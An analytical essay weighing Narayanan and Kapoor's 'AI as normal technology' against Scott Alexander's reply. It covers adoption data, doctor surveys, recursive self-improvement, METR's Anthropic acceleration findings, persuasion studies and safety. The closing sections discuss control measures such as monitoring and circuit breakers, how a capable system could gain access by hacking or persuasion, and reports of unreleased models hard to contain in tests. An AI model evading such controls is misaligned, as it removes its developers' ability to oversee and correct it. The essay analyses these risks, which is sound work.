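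### Do the most aggressive adopters set the pace?

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is unimpressed by averages of this kind. He replied to the essay in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The essay had argued that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 cases in which statistical predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, are used to make decisions about people, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. They warned of a hospital tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis somebody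 had already made.

Alexander thinks this evidence is out of date and comes from cautious adopters. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor needed meetings, a contract, IT staff and training, and even the boldest hospital is fairly careful, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can type a question. Alexander argues that language models are so general, and in some ways so much like a human assistant, that people can fit them into their work without asking their institution, and often against its rules. He expects the most aggressive adopters to determine how fast AI is adopted, and the cautious ones to matter less and less.

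He also doubts that hours of use measure importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. He suspects that this happened in the White House in April 2025, though the government denied it. In his scenario, the AI companies, the government and the armed forces matter most. He cites $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Of the three groups, the AI companies matter most because they face little regulation, know their own tools well and could use them to automate AI research.

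This is a good objection, and the guide doesn't answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander talks past them in his remarks on diffusion, and they promise to respond in a later essay. The disagreement is partly about what one wants to predict. National productivity depends on what millions of ordinary workers do, so the average depth of use, which is shallow, is the right measure for predicting it, and one firm that uses AI heavily makes little difference. But that average is much less relevant to the risk that an AI company automates its own research or an army hands decisions to software, because either could happen while receptionists rarely use AI.

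The gap between keen and ordinary adopters does seem to be growing. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of its business customers by use get 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms. OpenAI counts output in tokens, the small chunks of text that its models produce, so the figure measures how much firms use AI, not what they gain from it. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in presenting heavy use as a sign of leadership.

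### Do 76% of doctors consult ChatGPT?

The two sides seem to contradict each other on how many doctors use AI. Alexander writes that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and that from his own experience this "feels like the right number". Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the American Medical Association (AMA), say that only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

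Alexander's number comes from a poll of just over 100 doctors by the news outlet Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The poll included only doctors who already used general-purpose language models, as the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) explains. The 76% is therefore a share of those users. If, say, a quarter of all doctors used such models at the time, 76% of that quarter would be 19% of the profession.

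For *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025), the American Medical Association (AMA) drew 1,183 respondents from a national file of physicians and asked which of 15 uses of AI they incorporated into their practice. The 12% figure is for "assistive diagnosis", which Narayanan and Kapoor paraphrase in terms of a chatbot and a second opinion. Alexander describes doctors typing in a treatment plan and asking what they might have missed, and a doctor who does that now and then might well not tick "assistive diagnosis". So the AMA figure is probably too low for what he describes, but his own figure is much too high. Verasight's *Physicians Survey* (2025) gives a figure between the two.

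| Survey | Who answered | What the doctors reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, 2024 | Just over 100 doctors who already used language models | Using them in clinical decisions | 76% |
| AMA, November 2024 | 1,183 doctors from a national file | Assistive diagnosis | 12% |
| Verasight, 2025 | 840 doctors | Clinical decision support | 21% |
| AMA, early 2026 | 1,342 doctors | Assistive diagnosis | 17% |

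The guide makes fun of the rise from 11 to 12% as "a whopping 1 percentage point increase", but the next rise was five points. According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the share of doctors using AI to summarise research and standards of care also rose from 13% to 39%, making it the most common use. Looking up how to treat a condition is a good deal closer to a clinical decision than transcribing notes, so the guide's point that doctors mostly use AI for mundane tasks is weaker now than when it was published.

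The new report also corrects the AMA's original claim that 66% of doctors used AI in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor had repeated that a majority did. The AMA now divides the 66% into 48% who used at least one application and 18% who weren't sure what their practice offered. The 2026 figure comparable to the 48% is 72%, though it is based on a slightly longer list of uses.

None of this shows doctors handing their decisions over to ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to prevent that, and they think even an unreliable model is useful for catching errors. In the Sermo poll, 97% of doctors said they checked the models' output.

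### Why adoption feels so fast

Many people feel overwhelmed by AI, which is odd if it is spreading at an ordinary pace. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI really does reach people differently, and that their earlier explanation was mostly wrong. They had attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias that makes the change people are living through seem bigger than the ones they have already got used to.

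Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the internet in the 1990s. People heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and meanwhile they tried it at work or at a friend's house. When they finally bought a modem, the connection was slow and there wasn't much to look at, so they learned gradually while the internet improved. Because access came slowly, they didn't constantly have to decide whether to use it. New AI capabilities, by contrast, reach everyone at once. People have to decide whether to adopt a use as soon as they hear of it, often while someone is telling them they will be left behind, and those who don't use AI have to keep making that choice.

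Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that instant access probably made diffusion "slightly faster" but made it feel dramatically faster. They explain the feeling convincingly but offer no evidence for "slightly". The comparison with the PC suggests that cheap, easy access led people to start using AI at home considerably sooner.

### Firms, output and code in 2026

Official surveys of businesses find much lower adoption than surveys of workers. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work. Bick and colleagues noticed a similar gap earlier and suggested that employees bring in tools their employers haven't officially adopted, as they once did with online file storage. Alexander likewise argues that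 people bypass institutions. But firms still affect what workers get out of AI, and Gallup finds that employees take it up more when their organisation integrates it and their managers support it.

Any effect of AI on productivity is still hard to isolate. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries whose workers saved one percentage point more time with AI had productivity growth 2.7 points faster. The correlation was only 0.32, and it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. One point of saved time could not easily explain an extra 2.7 points of growth, so faster-growing industries may simply have adopted AI more readily. A FRED Blog post on spring 2026 figures says only that generative AI could show up in broader productivity statistics in the years ahead.

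Narayanan and Kapoor have studied why firms hold back from adopting AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that people who deploy AI name reliability as their main concern, and suggests that they may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. In February 2026 he, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser published the method behind their finding that reliability lags well behind accuracy. They tested whether an agent gives consistent results, still works after small changes in its environment, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can undo. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated or in charge of high-stakes work, but only two of these at once.

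This result explains slow adoption well, but it fits poorly with the claim that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reliability as separate from capability, but it is still a property of the AI system, and engineers can improve it without waiting for a court or a hospital to change. If firms are holding back mainly because agents are unreliable, adoption could speed up quite suddenly once the agents improve.

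Fast adoption should show first in software. Alexander cited Microsoft's chief executive, who said in 2025 that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is very fast adoption in the field where Alexander said it mattered. The best reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's June study of software engineers found a gap between lines of code and finished releases. Narayanan adds that at every company they examined that had blamed layoffs on AI, financial pressure explained the layoffs better. He thinks the reorganisation of work "has not really started yet", even in software.

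In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor promised a full analysis of diffusion speed, but they don't seem to have published it. As of August 2026, their list of their most important essays includes studies of law, science and software but nothing on how fast AI is spreading across the economy. They therefore still haven't replied to Alexander on this point, and the best measurements of diffusion come from Bick and his colleagues.

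## How well does the guide answer the authors of AI 2027?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on six points, including the speed of adoption. He also denies that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it, that "speculative" risks deserve less attention, and that distant risks can wait. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to some of this but decline to answer it point by point. They feel that his reply "mostly talks past us" because he has different cruxes, and that a full answer would probably talk past him too. They prefer moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten over the past year.

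That diagnosis fits the argument over superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people get most of their power from tools. By that standard, a modern human is already superintelligent compared with someone from before technology, and the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. Alexander mostly answers a different objection, that "intelligence" is too vague to compare. He cites a half-joking paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human, although a jumbo jet obviously is. He is right that a vague word can still describe a large difference, but this doesn't settle whether AI acting alone will outdo people using AI.

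The two sides understand each other well enough on self-improvement and safety. They disagree about what will happen, and several of Alexander's objections still stand.

### Can a lab get round the bottlenecks?

Alexander calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) the key disagreement and thinks the essay treats it as a side issue. He expects RSI to begin two to ten years after 2025 and to produce systems so capable that what AI can't do today would no longer matter. The essay predicts a gradual increase in automation, with no single moment when someone achieves RSI. Alexander agrees and forecasts no jumps himself, but points out that a smooth curve can still be extremely steep.

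Alexander also doubts the claimed limits on how fast AI can advance. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars to show how slowly AI learns when mistakes are dangerous. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He attributes the delay to how much data today's systems need, and he sees no reason why future systems should need as much.

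Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the guide that they should have been more explicit about RSI. They say it won't lead to superintelligence, because the "external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems" will remain however much a system improves its own design. This answer is good for medicine, where a new treatment may need trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. It is much weaker for research that an AI company does on its own computers. That research still needs chips, electricity and perhaps outside data, but it doesn't need patients, a regulator's approval or customers willing to change their habits. Better design can also ease the chip bottleneck, because a more efficient training method gets more out of the same chips.

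They have since made a similar concession about misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they write that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. An AI company that uses its newest model to develop the next one can also skip most of that process.

The guide is also inconsistent about how much RSI matters. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the main text that their framework holds even if AI improves itself, but in a footnote they say they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves RSI. Narayanan moved this exception to the start of his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by RSI.

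His main argument there is that people run together four kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others:

- **RSI** could mean anything from an automated search for small improvements, which researchers have had for years, to replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide.
- **Humanlike AI** would need abilities such as creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.
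- **Economically transformative AI** depends on reliability, regulation and reorganisation. Narayanan thinks current models could already get there over a couple of decades.
- **Superintelligence** runs into limits that no lab can remove. Chaos, for example, makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead.

These distinctions are useful, and they rule out a leap from "a model helped to train its successor" to "everyone loses their job". But Alexander's argument only requires one kind of progress to make the next much more likely, not to guarantee it. He suggests this could happen if a lab used a very capable system to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. A dangerous system might also do great damage without first transforming the economy.

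### Six days with an unpublished question

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that the field is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement (RSI). The most direct test of this claim is their team's August 2026 experiment, in which agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this method "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The method is strong because the agents can't look up the result and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

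One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer matches what a model was built for. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for calls to AI models and further credit for experiments. The agents' papers scored 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") on a six-point scale.

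The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five.

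Each agent had a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft. This reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and it never recommended acceptance. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The agents answered the serious criticisms by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers, which might make progress quick. They couldn't tell whether the stricter reviewers were reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

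The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first model and its software probably didn't cause them. It is less certain what the failures mean for RSI. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well.

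### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence from inside one of those companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

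The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow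 down. The term means, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Their earlier 2026 reports were *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Date | What the *AI 2027* writers reported |
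|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep over its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Measurable progress was nearer 75% of the scenario's pace |
| August 2026 | Forecasts were only slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
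| November 2026 | All the writers thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |

The November change rests more on METR's report than on anything else. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Forecasts that move this much in three months are a poor basis for naming a year. But the *AI 2027* writers publish numbers that can be shown to be wrong, and the surprise was in the direction Alexander had predicted.

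METR's finding doesn't contradict the August experiment. An agent with poor judgement can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher decides what to try. Suppose AI made part of the work instantaneous and didn't speed up the rest. A speed-up of 1.7 would then mean that AI had taken over about 41% of the original work. If human judgement made up a quarter of that work and AI never helped with it, research could go at most four times as fast. (This ignores computing power, which also limits research.) A fourfold speed-up would fall short of an explosion, but it would fit ten years of progress into two and a half.

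Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it had automated, which showed none at the highest level of automation. He argues that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating the whole process, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. His team had found that agents lack creativity and judgement, but he doesn't rely on this finding because he allows that agents may soon overcome it. He also says that human control could break down at "full RSI", when no people are left in the process, and that full RSI is a better target for regulation than superintelligence. This is a considerable change of emphasis from the guide, in which he and Kapoor explained why they hardly discuss RSI.

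### Forecasting and persuasion

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think both tasks have a high irreducible error, which is the error that remains however good the performer is, because the outcome is partly random. They also think people are already close to that limit.

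A simple calculation shows why this is plausible for forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% will score 0.22. Nearly all of both scores comes from chance, so extra skill improves the score very little.

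But nobody observes the 70%. A forecaster with better polls might rightly have said 90%, and then the unavoidable error would have been much smaller. Alexander objects that people keep mistaking the current record for the limit. He suggests that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. Researchers then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later found ways to combine many people's forecasts that did better still. Alexander grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that its limit might be exactly where people are now, but he sees no evidence for putting it there.

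Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that Alexander treats human ability as biological, when their point is that people improve through tools and training. They quote him saying that evolution on the savanna never selected for good forecasting. He does say that, but he also spends much of the section on better tools and methods, so the reply doesn't answer his main point. They accept that better data can lower the irreducible error, and add that progress in AI may improve both human and AI forecasting.

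That addition makes the prediction much harder to test. If the human team can use the best AI available, it can copy the AI's forecast and never lose. The essay mentions only "simple automated tools", and a fair test should limit the team to those.

The prediction about persuasion has had a harder test. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had also discounted such tests in advance. They noted that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity needn't show that AI could talk anyone into something dangerous.

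The result does weaken their reason for the prediction. Professional canvassers are trained humans, and if AI can raise nearly three times as much as they do, the canvassers can't have been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. One could still argue that people resist much harder when their own interests are at stake, but that argument doesn't rest on irreducible error. The result also matters for safety, because the essay says AI will be easier to control if superhuman persuasion "turns out to be an unfounded concern".

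### Control without alignment

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They have in mind ordinary engineering safeguards. A company can give an agent access only to the files it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its changes reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean that a person should approve every action, which they think would soon turn into rubber-stamping.

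Alexander agrees that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if it stays there. He expects them to fail later, and explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Alexander says that even intelligence agencies, which have excellent computer security, have to worry about whether their own staff are spies. He thinks it is better not to build an enemy like Mossad in the first place.

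The analogy overlooks that Mossad is dangerous partly because it has a state's money, agents and weapons, whereas an AI system starts with whatever access people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor usefully distinguish capability from power, and their safety plan is to keep very capable systems from gaining power. But a system good enough at breaking into computers or persuading people can acquire access that nobody gave it. In the essay, they call control "much more tractable" if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. So the safety half of their thesis depends on a limit to capabilities, even though the economic half doesn't.

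Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail in low-stakes uses before anyone trusts them with high-stakes ones. Alexander responds with the example of Grok, the social network X's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an untested update. The company briefly took it down, then restored it. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a company may skip the tests and that people may keep using a product after it fails in public.

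They also disagree about how to treat a risk that may turn out to be zero. The essay calls such risks speculative and puts catastrophic misalignment first among them. Alexander compares this with early March 2020, when some people played down the new coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. He argues that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of being safe. The guide doesn't address this or the Mossad argument, and neither has much to do with differences in vocabulary.

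Their May 2026 essay says more about safety, but it responds to a different argument, from the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepts their economic argument and thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They doubt that restricting access to powerful models can gain more than a few months, because openly available models soon match them. They would rather strengthen the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

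This is a reasonable plan against criminals who misuse AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it needs competent policymaking, which the United States often lacks. It would do little against a system that escapes its developer's control. It is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan's later suggestion about full RSI. A law against full RSI would have to come before the harm, so it would be extraordinary by at least the first of their three criteria. They do allow precaution where the case is strong enough, and they may need to rely on that here.

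The difficulty of control is becoming a practical question inside the AI companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later in November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Some of those insiders think the problem is fixable, and a failure in a test is much better than one outside it. But these companies have more expertise in AI than almost any hospital or bank, and if they are struggling, the claim that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" looks wrong. Holding back a release is the kind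 of checkpoint Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, but it gives little protection if the company keeps using the model for its own research.
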